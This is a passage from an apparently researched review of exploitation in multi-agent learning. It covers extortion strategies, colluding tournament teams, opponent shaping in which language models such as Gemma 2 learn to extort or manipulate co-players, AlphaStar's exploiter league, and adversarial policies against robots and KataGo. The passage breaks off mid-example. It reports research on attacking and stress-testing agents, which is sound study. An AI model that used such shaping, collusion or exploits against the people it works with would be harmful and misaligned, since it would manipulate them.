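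Other strategies can drive out extortioners and their relatives altogether. In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) tested another of Press and Dyson's zero-determinant strategies, which holds every opponent's average at 2, against Pavlov, which repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. The zero-determinant strategy won their direct contests by 2.45 to 2, but its players averaged only 2 against each other, while Pavlov players averaged 3 against each other. Pavlov therefore had the higher average in any mixture of the two and drove the other strategy extinct, both in the equations and in simulations with 1,024 players.

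Mutation also undermines these strategies, because they depend on precise relationships among the four probabilities that a random change usually breaks. When Adami and Hintze started populations with the same strategy and allowed mutations, the strategy evolved into a forgiving cooperator, even though it could outcompete that cooperator without mutations.

Stewart and Plotkin, in *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013), found that selection replaces extortioners with generous strategies, which extortioners can't displace. A generous strategy enforces a similar equation, but measures both scores from 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, instead of 1. If the two scores average less than 3, the generous player loses more. Two generous players get 3 each.

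Extortioners may nevertheless help cooperation evolve. Against players who always defect, an extortioner soon defects too and gets the same score of 1, so extortioners can replace defectors by chance. Pavlov can then replace the extortioners. In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, large populations escaped mutual defection more easily when extortion was an available strategy.

Extortion persisted in the same simulations when populations were very small, up to about ten players. Success in such small populations depends on outscoring a few rivals, and an extortioner lowers its rivals' scores as well as raising its own. With two players, the extortioner meets only its victim and never scores less than its victim does. For one common form of the game, Hilbe and colleagues calculated that Pavlov beats extortioners whenever the population is larger than $1+\chi$, or more than four players if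 $\chi=3$.

Extortion can also last in large populations if the two sides belong to separate groups, such as hosts and the microbes living in them, because extortioners then never play each other. Once the victims cooperate fully, an extortioner could score 5 instead of 3.73 by always defecting, but the victims would then adapt and stop cooperating. An extortioner therefore does best over time if it is slow to change its strategy.

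Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts and microbes that evolved at different speeds. At equal speeds, neither side could extort the other. When the microbes adapted faster, they did better at first, but the hosts later evolved extortion and took more than 90% of the gains from cooperation. Biologists call this advantage of evolving slowly the Red King effect. Stubbornness can also protect potential victims. *Outlearning extortioners* proposes "unbending" strategies to foster fairness when the extortioner is the one that adapts.

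### Strategies that recognise each other

Extortioners do worst against each other, but they could avoid this if they could recognise one another. Adami and Hintze gave their zero-determinant players a tag, so that they cooperated with each other and held outsiders to a payoff of 2. Against players who always defect, the tagged players took over if they started as more than 20% of the population. The threshold rose to 69% if the other players could also recognise and cooperate with each other. Opponents might also evolve to copy the tag, so Adami and Hintze expected the advantage to be short-lived.

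Players without visible tags can identify themselves through their moves. A team from the University of Southampton won a 2004 tournament that recreated Axelrod's contests this way. The organisers allowed several entries from each researcher and added noise, which sometimes reversed a player's move. Rogers, Dash and colleagues entered four teams of 28 programs, as they explain in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (2007).

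Each program opened with a fixed sequence of moves that served as a password. What it did next depended on the opponent:

- An ordinary team member cooperated with other members and defected against outsiders.
- When it met its team's leader, it kept cooperating while the leader defected, which gave the leader 5 points a round and the member 0.
- The winning team's leader played tit-for-tat against outsiders, after two cooperative moves to restore trust.

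The winning leader scored 13% more than the best competitor outside the team. The university's announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team*, described the method as collusion.

In later experiments, Rogers and colleagues entered small teams in tournaments with 18 standard strategies and reversed one move in ten at random. A leader with one helper won 48% of the tournaments, and a leader with four helpers won 96%. These wins depended on the helpers, since ordinary tit-for-tat ranked well below the best strategies in the same tournaments.

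Despite their sacrifice, the helpers scored fairly well, because team members that had recognised each other kept cooperating through noise. Two tit-for-tat players, by contrast, often fall into long exchanges of retaliation after a single accidental defection. With four helpers, the leader averaged 2.57 points a round, the helpers about 2.29 and the best outsider 2.22. In tournaments without noise, other strategies can maintain cooperation just as well, and helpers generally end up near the bottom.

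This difference matters for attempts to discourage teams. One proposal was to remove the lowest-scoring player after each round-robin, on the assumption that the helpers would be eliminated first. In noisy tournaments, removing players by cumulative score made teams stronger, and teams with at least two helpers won every time. Using only scores from the latest round-robin reduced a five-player team's win rate to 55%, mainly because single results depended more on luck.

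An impostor who learned the leader's password could have exploited the helpers. To prevent this, the team gave the leader a different password from the one ordinary members used, and members stopped cooperating if a supposed teammate behaved unexpectedly. The format also protected the team, because each pair of programs met only once and opponents couldn't evolve between matches. For the 2005 tournament, the organisers limited each institution to 20 players. Southampton won the noisy event again, by 5%, and teams took three of the top four places in the event without noise.

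### Steering an opponent that learns

Press and Dyson's extortioner keeps one strategy while its victim learns. A player using opponent shaping goes further and accounts for how its own behaviour will change what the opponent learns.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method of this kind called LOLA. Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ be the numbers that define the two players' strategies, and let $V^1$ and $V^2$ be their expected total payoffs. A naive learner treats the opponent as fixed and moves $\theta^1$ in the direction that most increases $V^1$. LOLA instead tries to increase $V^1$ as it will be after the opponent's next learning step:

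$$\theta^1\leftarrow\theta^1+\delta\,\nabla_1V^1+\delta\eta\,(\nabla_2V^1)^{T}\,\nabla_1\nabla_2V^2.$$

Here $\delta$ and $\eta$ are the two players' step sizes. The last term combines how a change in the opponent's strategy would affect player 1's payoff with how player 1's strategy influences the direction of the opponent's next step. For example, if player 1 rewards cooperation, the opponent will learn to cooperate more.

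The experiments used payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator got −3. Two naive learners ended up defecting and averaged −1.98. Two LOLA learners usually reached tit-for-tat and averaged −1.06. When LOLA played a naive learner, LOLA scored −1.28 and the naive learner scored −1.54, which is still better than the payoff for mutual defection.

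LOLA looks only one learning step ahead and assumes the opponent is naive, so when both players use it, each is wrong about the other. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each player expects to shape the other without having to adapt itself. This did little harm in the prisoner's dilemma. But in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and both lose 100 points if neither swerves, *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) found that two LOLA players averaged −86.

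Lu and colleagues' own method, M-FOS, plans over many learning steps. It treats a whole repeated game as a single move in a larger game. After each repeated game, the opponent updates its strategy and M-FOS chooses a new one. Training rewards M-FOS for its total score over 100 such updates, without telling it how the opponent learns. The results in the prisoner's dilemma were:

| Players | First player's average | Second player's average |
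|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS and naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The naive learner did worse against M-FOS than if it had always defected, which guarantees at least −2. M-FOS began with tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between a strategy resembling extortion and plain defection. The learner changed its strategy only a little at a time, so it was always responding to a strategy that M-FOS had already dropped. This couldn't work against an opponent that immediately found its best response, and M-FOS instead learned a strategy close to Press and Dyson's extortion.

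The result against LOLA depended on the method used to train M-FOS. A genetic algorithm found the exploit, while a standard reinforcement-learning method led both players to scores of about −1.03, close to mutual cooperation. Foerster and colleagues had found that anticipating one level further gave no benefit against LOLA, but warned that a broader search might find a way to exploit LOLA.

Two M-FOS players mostly reached tit-for-tat. Lu and colleagues first trained them against naive learners, where shaping increases reward, and gradually replaced the naive learners with other M-FOS players. They introduced this schedule because the outcome of training two M-FOS players together from the start depends heavily on their initial strategies.

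### Shaping among language models

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) applied the same idea to Gemma 2, a Google language model with 2 billion parameters. The learner updated after every game of 20 rounds. The shaper saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after five games, so its training reflected how the learner changed.

Two ordinary learners both ended up defecting and earned 1 point each per round. When one was a shaper, it averaged 3.96 points per round and its opponent averaged 0.10, although the opponent could have secured at least 1 by always defecting. Without the shaping method, giving one player extra information about past rounds didn't produce this result.

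Shaping also helped the opponent when the researchers changed the shaper's rewards so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome. Every run then reached cooperation, and the opponent averaged 2.86. These experiments used only one small model, which chose between two fixed words and couldn't negotiate.

A model can also adapt without any update to its parameters, by responding to what has happened so far in a game. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, using small sequence models (language models are one kind of sequence model). Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced, so they learned to infer this during the game and respond accordingly.

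This ability made the agents vulnerable. When the researchers froze an agent that had trained only against fixed strategies and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to extort it. They then trained two of these extortioners against each other, and both became more cooperative. Press and Dyson's extortioners, which never change their strategies, would have ended in mutual defection. These agents were still adapting, so each succeeded in pressuring the other to cooperate.

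Agents that trained on the full mixture of opponents also learned to cooperate. They learned to defect against each other if the researchers removed the fixed strategies or told each agent whom it was playing. In both cases, the agents didn't need to work out how their opponent behaved, so they didn't develop the adaptability that made extortion possible.

A language model that already tends to cooperate can still learn to defect. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several models with ordinary reinforcement learning on the prisoner's dilemma and two bargaining games, and the models became greedy in all three. Such agents could then exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model that was too cooperative when set to use little reasoning.

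The researchers got better results with Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that needs much less computation than LOLA. Ordinary training reinforces an action according to its advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than expected. If $A^1_t$ and $A^2_t$ are the two players' advantages at step $t$, the method replaces $A^1_t$ with

$$A^1_t+\beta\gamma\,A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k,$$

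where $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term and $\gamma$, which is less than 1, gives recent steps more weight. If player 1 has been doing well, the sum is positive and training reinforces actions that help player 2. If player 1 has been doing badly, training discourages those actions. The calculation requires both players' rewards during training, but the finished agent doesn't need them.

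The agents also trained against saved copies of their earlier versions. They learned to cooperate with cooperative partners and punish greedy ones. When Piche and colleagues froze one of these agents and trained a greedy learner against it, the learner failed to exploit it and moved towards cooperation. This is encouraging, but the learner used ordinary reinforcement learning. A broader search might still find a way to exploit the agent, as M-FOS did with LOLA, which had also seemed hard to exploit.

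## AlphaStar: a StarCraft league with built-in exploiters

Piche and colleagues tested their cooperative agents against a greedy learner after training. DeepMind instead ran attackers throughout the training of AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II, so that AlphaStar could learn from each weakness they found.

Two-player StarCraft II is a zero-sum game. Each player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the other's buildings, seeing only the parts of the map near their own units. Players choose one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step. A game takes thousands of steps.

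### Why self-play wasn't enough

Types of army in StarCraft beat each other in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, so self-play can cycle through the same strategies. DeepMind's blog post *AlphaStar* (2019) describes a further problem. Some strategies are easier to improve than others, so the agent practises those and abandons the rest, which then look worse than they are. For example, an agent that has learned to fight with ground units will lose more often when it first builds aircraft, and it is very unlikely to discover by chance the long series of actions that would make the aircraft useful.

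The developers therefore started every agent from a network trained on 971,000 recorded games to imitate human players. They penalised agents when their actions differed too much from this network's, and sometimes rewarded the main agents for following a strategy from a human game. In a simplified test, agents trained with all three methods reached a rating of 1,540. Agents trained without any human data reached 149, below the 603 of the game's built-in "elite" opponent.

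Vinyals and colleagues also compared ways of choosing opponents, before adding any exploiters:

| Opponents during training | Rating | Worst win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hardest most often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest version, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

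The last column averages the worst result over the course of training. Plain self-play was rated almost as high as the best method, but it typically lost more than half its games to at least one of its own earlier versions. Fictitious self-play forgot much less but learned slowly, because many of its games were against much weaker opponents.

### Three kinds of agent

The full league had twelve learning agents, four for each race. Each agent regularly added a frozen copy of itself to the league, which held almost 900 such copies after 44 days.

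| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Opponents | Current main agents and all frozen players | Main agents only | All frozen players |
| When the league adds a copy | Every 2 billion steps | After winning over 70% of games against all three main agents, or after 4 billion steps | After winning over 70% of games against every player in the league, or after 2 billion steps |
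| Reset to the human-imitating network | Never | After every copy | 25% chance after every copy |

Main agents play 35% of their games in self-play and 50% against frozen players of every kind, facing the hardest opponents most often. The remaining 15% are against past main exploiters and older main agents that they can no longer beat. If there are none, they use these games for self-play.

A main exploiter only has to beat the current main agents, and other agents may beat it easily. Early on, it may lose so often that it has nothing to learn from. If its chance of winning is below 20%, it plays half its games against older copies of the main agents, with those close to its own strength chosen more often. Resetting the exploiter each time a copy of it is saved encourages it to find a different weakness.

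League exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the league can beat. No main exploiter trains against them, so they don't have to defend their own weaknesses.

DeepMind compares the exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws in the player's game. The frozen copies serve the same purpose as Rosin and Belew's hall of fame.

### How the league weights opponents

When agent $A$ needs a frozen opponent, the league picks player $B$ from the set of candidates $\mathcal{C}$ with probability

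$$P(B)=\frac{f(\Pr[A\text{ beats }B])}{\sum_{C\in\mathcal{C}}f(\Pr[A\text{ beats }C])}.$$

The usual weighting is $f_{\text{hard}}(x)=(1-x)^p$, which favours opponents that $A$ rarely beats. A larger $p$ concentrates more of the games on the hardest opponents. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use $f_{\text{var}}(x)=x(1-x)$, which is highest for opponents they beat half the time.

Suppose $A$ beats three frozen players 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. With $p=2$, their weights under the usual rule are $0.1^2=0.01$, $0.5^2=0.25$ and $0.8^2=0.64$, which add up to 0.90. Dividing each weight by this total gives the shares in the fourth column:

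| Opponent | $A$'s win rate | Equal shares | Hardest first ($p=2$) | Closest match first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| Equal | 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| Strong | 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The weighting matters most when a successful exploit is rare. If a main agent beats each of 899 players 95% of the time but beats a 900th only 10% of the time, equal shares would give that last player one game in 900. With $p=2$, it gets about 26% of the games. Fictitious self-play improves the agent's average result, so the agent can do well while ignoring a single opponent. This weighting pushes it to improve its worst results instead.

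### What the exploiters added

To measure the exploiters' contribution, the researchers trained smaller leagues on one map with only Protoss players. The main agents' rating was 1,540 without exploiters, 1,693 with main exploiters and 1,824 with both kinds. The opponents used for these ratings included 40 early exploiters from the full league, so the ratings may favour agents that had practised against exploiters.

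Another measure, relative population performance, compares whole leagues. It is the expected result when each league plays its least exploitable mixture of agents against the other's. The figure rose from 6% without exploiters to 35% with main exploiters and 62% with both kinds of exploiter. Vinyals and colleagues don't report the main agents' worst win rates against past versions for the leagues with exploiters, so the exploiters' effect on a single agent's worst match is less clear.

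In the full league, main agents got steadily better against 17 test strategies trained without exploiters. The league had about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles involving at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. The main agents therefore nearly formed a simple ranking by strength, even though they had trained among opponents that beat each other in cycles.

DeepMind then had the agents play anonymously on Battle.net, StarCraft's official matchmaking service. The final agents won 61 of 90 games and were rated above 99.8% of ranked players, reaching Grandmaster, the highest division, with all three races. The networks they started from, which were trained to imitate humans, were rated above 84% of players.

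Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged that this test didn't measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that in the recorded games, some Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, an early attack with gun turrets. AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively, so it often lacked information about what its opponent was preparing.

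### Policy-space response oracles

AlphaStar's league is closely related to a more general algorithm, policy-space response oracles or PSRO, which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. A policy is a complete way of playing the game, and an oracle is a procedure that finds a good response to an opponent. For two players, PSRO works as follows:

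1. Give each player a set containing one policy, such as playing at random.
2. Play every policy in one set against every policy in the other, and record the average results in a table.
3. Use the table to choose a mixture for each player, meaning how often to use each policy in its set.
4. For each player, train a new policy against opponents drawn from the other player's mixture.
5. Add the new policies to the sets and return to step 2.

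If the mixture in step 3 always contains only the newest policy, PSRO becomes the learner that trains only against its latest opponent. Equal weights on all past policies make it fictitious play. If the mixtures form a Nash equilibrium of the table, PSRO becomes an older algorithm called double oracle.

Double oracle always reaches a Nash equilibrium in a finite two-player zero-sum game if step 4 finds exact best responses. If neither player's best response does better than that player's current mixture, the mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game. If a best response does better, it must be new to the set, and there are only finitely many strategies to add.

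In rock-paper-scissors, a player that starts with rock adds paper and then scissors. With all three in the table, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and nobody can improve on it. This is the worst case, because the algorithm had to list every strategy in the game. Many larger games probably require listing a much smaller share of their strategies, but in the worst case Go or StarCraft would have far too many to list.

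Practical versions replace the exact best response in step 4 with reinforcement learning. According to *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022), this requires a lot of data and may not find a good response, especially in complex tasks. So a new policy that gains nothing no longer proves that the mixtures are at equilibrium.

Convergence doesn't strictly require best responses. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) notes that it is enough to keep adding new policies for each player. But this only guarantees convergence eventually, so a project that stops after a few hundred policies may still be far from equilibrium.

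The table is also approximate, because researchers estimate its entries from a limited number of games. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies playing these games as the method's main use of computation and proposes a version without them. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to reduce how much experience PSRO needs.

Lanctot and colleagues tested PSRO in Leduc poker, where they could calculate exploitability exactly. PSRO's exploitability fell faster at first than that of a neural-network version of fictitious play, but then levelled off, and fictitious play ended up less exploitable. They suggest this is because PSRO picks one whole policy at the start of a game, while fictitious play learned more accurate probabilities for individual decisions later in the game. But PSRO won more from fixed, flawed opponents.

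They also showed why training with a single partner is risky. In a laser-tag game, agents that had trained together earned 34% to 72% less reward, depending on the map, when paired with agents from other runs of the same experiment. A faster, parallel version of PSRO reduced the loss to between 6% and 15%.

AlphaStar's league weights opponents by their results against the learner instead of calculating an equilibrium. It also keeps training the same main agents and assigns other agents to look for particular kinds of weakness. These changes make training practical in a huge game, but they don't restore the guarantee.

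*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) froze the highest-rated agents from several methods and trained a new exploiter against each. The exploiter won about 94% of the time against the league-trained agent and 95% to 100% of the time against the agent trained by fictitious self-play. League training and PSRO made agents somewhat harder to exploit, but every agent eventually lost to its exploiter more often than it won.

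### Replications with less computing

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) at the Chinese company Tencent tried to reproduce AlphaStar's league in *TStarBot-X*. They ran 6,300 games at a time, compared with AlphaStar's 192,000, and trained only Zerg players. The main agent kept improving, but after five days the league contained few different strategies.

The exploiters' resets caused much of the problem. With DeepMind's resources, an exploiter could restart from the human-imitating network and catch up with the main agents within a day or two. Han and colleagues calculated that the same number of training steps would take them more than ten days. When they shortened the training, the exploiters were too weak to threaten the main agent, which never reset and so kept getting further ahead. Games between two Zerg players also offered fewer new strategies to discover.

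They made it easier for exploiters to catch up in two ways. Some exploiters started from networks that imitated a particular kind of human play, such as an early rush with workers. Others continued from earlier exploiters. One type continued from the past exploiter that did best against the main agent. Another continued from one that won 20% to 50% of its games, which provided opponents of about the right strength and left room for different strategies. The resulting league was more varied, and its main agent beat two players from Master, the division below Grandmaster, 5–0 after 26 days and 4–1 after 33 days, though neither player was a Zerg specialist.

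Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, later built ROA-Star. In their reimplementation of AlphaStar, the exploiters gradually stopped finding weaknesses in the main agent. The original league's main exploiters had also done worse over time, which Vinyals and colleagues took as evidence that the main agents had become more robust. But as with the failed attacks on chess programs, the search for weaknesses may just have become too difficult.

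ROA-Star gave exploiters human strategies as explicit goals. Each strategy specified the first 20 buildings and units to make and what else to use during the game. Some exploiters copied the main agent and refined one of its most successful strategies to look for weaknesses in the details of the main agent's play. Others started from the human-imitating network and learned a strategy that the main agent carried out badly. Each exploiter kept its goal until its next reset, which focused its training on one possible weakness.

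The researchers also trained agents to predict hidden parts of the opponent's strategy and rewarded them for scouting that improved the predictions. After five days, they measured each version's win rate against its most difficult opponent among the other versions' main agents:

| Version | Worst win rate |
|---|---|
| Reimplemented AlphaStar | 6% |
| With randomly chosen exploiter goals | 12% |
| With selected exploiter goals | 21% |
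| With opponent prediction and scouting | 19% |
| With selected goals, prediction and scouting (ROA-Star) | 50% |

After ten days of training, ROA-Star's lowest win rate against any model from either league was 44%, compared with 1% for the reimplemented AlphaStar. The original AlphaStar trained for longer with far more compute, so it might well have done better than the reimplementation. TStarBot-X had already shown that the original design can work poorly at a smaller scale.

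After ROA-Star had trained for 50 days, three professionals each played 20 games against it on one map and were encouraged to look for weaknesses. ROA-Star won 32 of the 60 games. Its win rate fell as the professionals learned how it played, but none of them found a strategy that beat it consistently. This is a better test of exploitability than AlphaStar's anonymous games, though 20 games gave each player limited time to experiment.

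Later leagues differ in what they train agents to do. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a poker player in a league against its own past versions and a fixed group of deliberately flawed players, which it practises exploiting. In *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a league for a card game with chance and hidden information, the agent that won the most games was not the one that beat the most opponents. Some training recipes produced agents that beat weak opponents by wide margins, and others produced agents that narrowly beat everyone.

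### When an adversary sabotages the game

*A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) points out that PSRO's theoretical guarantees do not extend beyond two-player zero-sum games. Exploiters can also become useless outside those games. In a cooperative game, an agent rewarded for its partner's low score can stop cooperating, even though this ruins its own score too. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah et al., 2025) calls this self-sabotage.

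In a small game based on their example, both players receive the same payoff:

| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D | Partner plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner plays A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Learner plays B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An adversary that minimizes the learner's score always plays E. The learner then gets −1 whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn. In StarCraft, by contrast, an exploiter has to play well to beat its opponent.

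Lauffer and colleagues require the adversary's policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner. E doesn't meet this requirement, because C or D always scores more. If the learner plays A, the adversary can still choose D, which is the best response to B. The learner then scores 0 but can improve by playing B more often. If it plays B too often, the adversary switches to C. Training settles when the learner plays A and B equally, which guarantees an average of 0.5 against any partner that meets the requirement. In a zero-sum game the requirement changes nothing, since minimizing the opponent's score is already a best response to that opponent.

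Their algorithm, Rational Policy Gradient, applies this rule by giving the adversary a separate training partner called a manipulator. The adversary learns only to increase its own reward when playing with the manipulator. The manipulator learns to behave in ways that lead the adversary to adopt policies that expose the real partner's weaknesses. If $\theta$ and $\theta^M$ are the numbers that define the adversary's and manipulator's policies, the basic updates are

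$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\nabla_\theta U(\theta,\theta^M),\qquad
\theta^M\leftarrow\theta^M+\beta\nabla_{\theta^M}O(\theta').$$

Here $U$ is the adversary's reward when playing with the manipulator, $O$ is higher when the real partner scores less when playing with the adversary, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. As in LOLA, the manipulator looks one learning step ahead. The researchers discard the manipulator after training.

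They tested the method in Overcooked, a game where two cooks prepare and serve food together. One existing method trains agents to score well with their own partners but badly with others, in the hope of producing different styles of play. On a small kitchen map, its agents scored an average of 240 with their own partners and 1.25 with others, because they blocked the plate dispenser when paired with an unfamiliar partner. Agents trained with Rational Policy Gradient averaged 240 in both cases, which suggests that this kitchen allows few truly incompatible styles.

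The method also found a real weakness in an agent trained by self-play. The agent relied on both cooks moving clockwise around the kitchen. An adversary that moved anticlockwise reduced the score from 240 to 4.6, even though moving anticlockwise would work well with a suitable partner.

Adversarial training had more mixed results in a game where two players earn rewards by collecting coins of the same colour. With the ordinary method, the adversary sabotaged the game by not collecting coins, and the learner earned no reward. Against one kind of attack that avoided sabotage, an agent trained with Rational Policy Gradient averaged 0.72, compared with 0.16 for an agent trained by self-play. Against another, it averaged 0.88, slightly below the self-play agent's 0.96.

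*PopuLoRA* (2026) trains language models to reason by using one population as teachers and another as students. When a single model wrote problems for itself, it settled on a narrow range that it could reliably write and solve, well before it reached the limits of its ability. In PopuLoRA, teachers earn rewards for writing problems that are difficult for the particular student they meet, and students earn rewards when an automatic checker accepts their answers. Because teachers gain when students struggle, this kind of training also depends on keeping the problems solvable.

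## Simulated robots and Go: weak opponents that beat self-play champions

The exploiters in AlphaStar's league trained against agents that kept learning. A finished agent is an easier target because it no longer changes and an attacker can practise against it without limit. A way of playing that is learned to make one fixed opponent fail is called an adversarial policy. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained such policies against simulated robots, and some of the attackers won while lying on the ground.

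### Robots that lost to opponents on the ground

The victims came from an earlier project that trained pairs of simulated robots to play games against randomly chosen older versions of each other for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. In Kick and Defend, one robot takes a penalty kick and the other keeps goal. In a sumo game, a robot wins by staying on its feet after its opponent falls.

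Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and trained an attacker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the steps used to train the victim. The attacker had no access to the victim's network and could learn only from how the victim moved.

In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for the ordinary blocker. The attacker fell into a contorted position without ever standing up, and the runner then fell over even though the attacker hadn't touched it.

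To find out why, the researchers replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position:

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against a runner that can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Trained attacker | 86% | 1% at most |

Seeing its opponent helped the runner against an ordinary blocker but made it perform much worse against the attacker. The attacker was therefore winning by influencing what the runner observed, since it barely blocked the runner physically.

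To test whether any strange behaviour would confuse the victims, the researchers used one opponent that moved at random and another that didn't move at all. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and sumo. They won 30% to 50% in Kick and Defend, perhaps because a kicker can miss even an undefended goal. Random opponents also made the activity in the victims' networks almost as unusual as the attackers did. In most of these games, then, unfamiliarity alone didn't defeat the victim, and the attacker had to find particular positions that did.

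The attack was less reliable in sumo, where an attacker that falls over loses at once. The attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did. The attacker did much worse when both robots had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because the victim then observed only 15 numbers describing the attacker's joints, instead of 24. A four-legged robot may also be harder to topple.

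Training the runner further against the attacker reduced the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first one had. The new attacker blocked the runner by lying on the ground and tripping it.

### More training opponents

In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested whether training against a wider range of opponents would make an agent harder to exploit. They trained one agent against a population of opponents that differed only in their random starting networks, then froze the agent and trained new attackers against it.

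One of their games was a version of the laser tag that Lanctot and colleagues had used to test PSRO. Against agents trained by self-play for 25 million steps, an attacker needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to start winning. Against an agent trained with 80 opponents, it needed almost twice as many. All 80 opponents trained for as long as the agent did, so this protection took 81 times the training of a single agent. Attackers that kept training eventually beat the population-trained agents too. Their average results against the self-play agents, by contrast, got worse after 20 million steps, apparently because training had become unstable.

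In the other game, Simple Push, only one player knows which of two landmarks is the target. Attacks failed until the researchers let the players send each other signals that had no effect on the game. An ideal player would ignore these signals, but they gave the attacker a new way to confuse its victim. Training against two opponents was enough to make the victim significantly harder to exploit, and training against 16 had no clear added benefit. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends on how many broad strategies a game allows. If so, a game like Go might require a great many opponents.

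### Training an attacker against KataGo

Simulated robots are not especially skilled, so better players might not have had such weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who will win, and a search to explore what might follow. The researchers estimate that the network alone plays like a weak professional, and that KataGo is superhuman when it searches more than 128 positions, or visits, before each move.

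The attacker was a similar program with a much smaller network, and it started out playing at random. It trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's moves too would have taught it to imitate its victim. It lost nearly every game at first, but it could still learn from them because its training included other tasks, such as predicting which player would end up owning each point on the board.

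An ordinary Go program uses its own network to predict both players' moves. This works in self-play, where the two players are the same, but the attacker's network would be a poor guide to KataGo's replies. Whenever the attacker's search reached KataGo's turn, it therefore drew a move from KataGo's own network. At its own turns, it went from position $x$ to the move $c$ with the highest value of

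$$\bar V(c)+\alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average estimated result of the positions explored after move $c$, and $\pi(c)$ is the probability the attacker's network gives to that move. $S$ is the number of positions searched from a given point onward in which it is the attacker's turn or the game is over. The constant $\alpha$ controls how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried.

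This method requires being able to run KataGo's network on any position, which anyone with a copy of the program can do, but it doesn't require seeing the network's weights. It also treats KataGo as playing without search. Predicting KataGo's moves more accurately would mean running its full search at each of its turns, which would multiply the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

To give the attacker a chance of winning, Wang and colleagues first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo. They moved on to a stronger version whenever the attacker won more than half its games. In the longest run, once the attacker could beat the final network, they gave KataGo increasing amounts of search, up to 131,072 visits a move, and required a 75% win rate at each step.

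### The pass attack

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group. Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the computer rules used here, each player then scores one point for each of their stones on the board and each empty point in an area that touches only their stones.

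On this small board, the attacker plays X and KataGo plays O:

```
. . . . . . .
. . X O . . .
. . . . . . .
. . . O O O O
. . . O X X X
. . . O X . X
. . . O X X .
```

KataGo seems to control everything outside the bottom-right corner. Two people would agree that the lone X near the top can't survive, remove it, and give KataGo the win by 40 points to 9.

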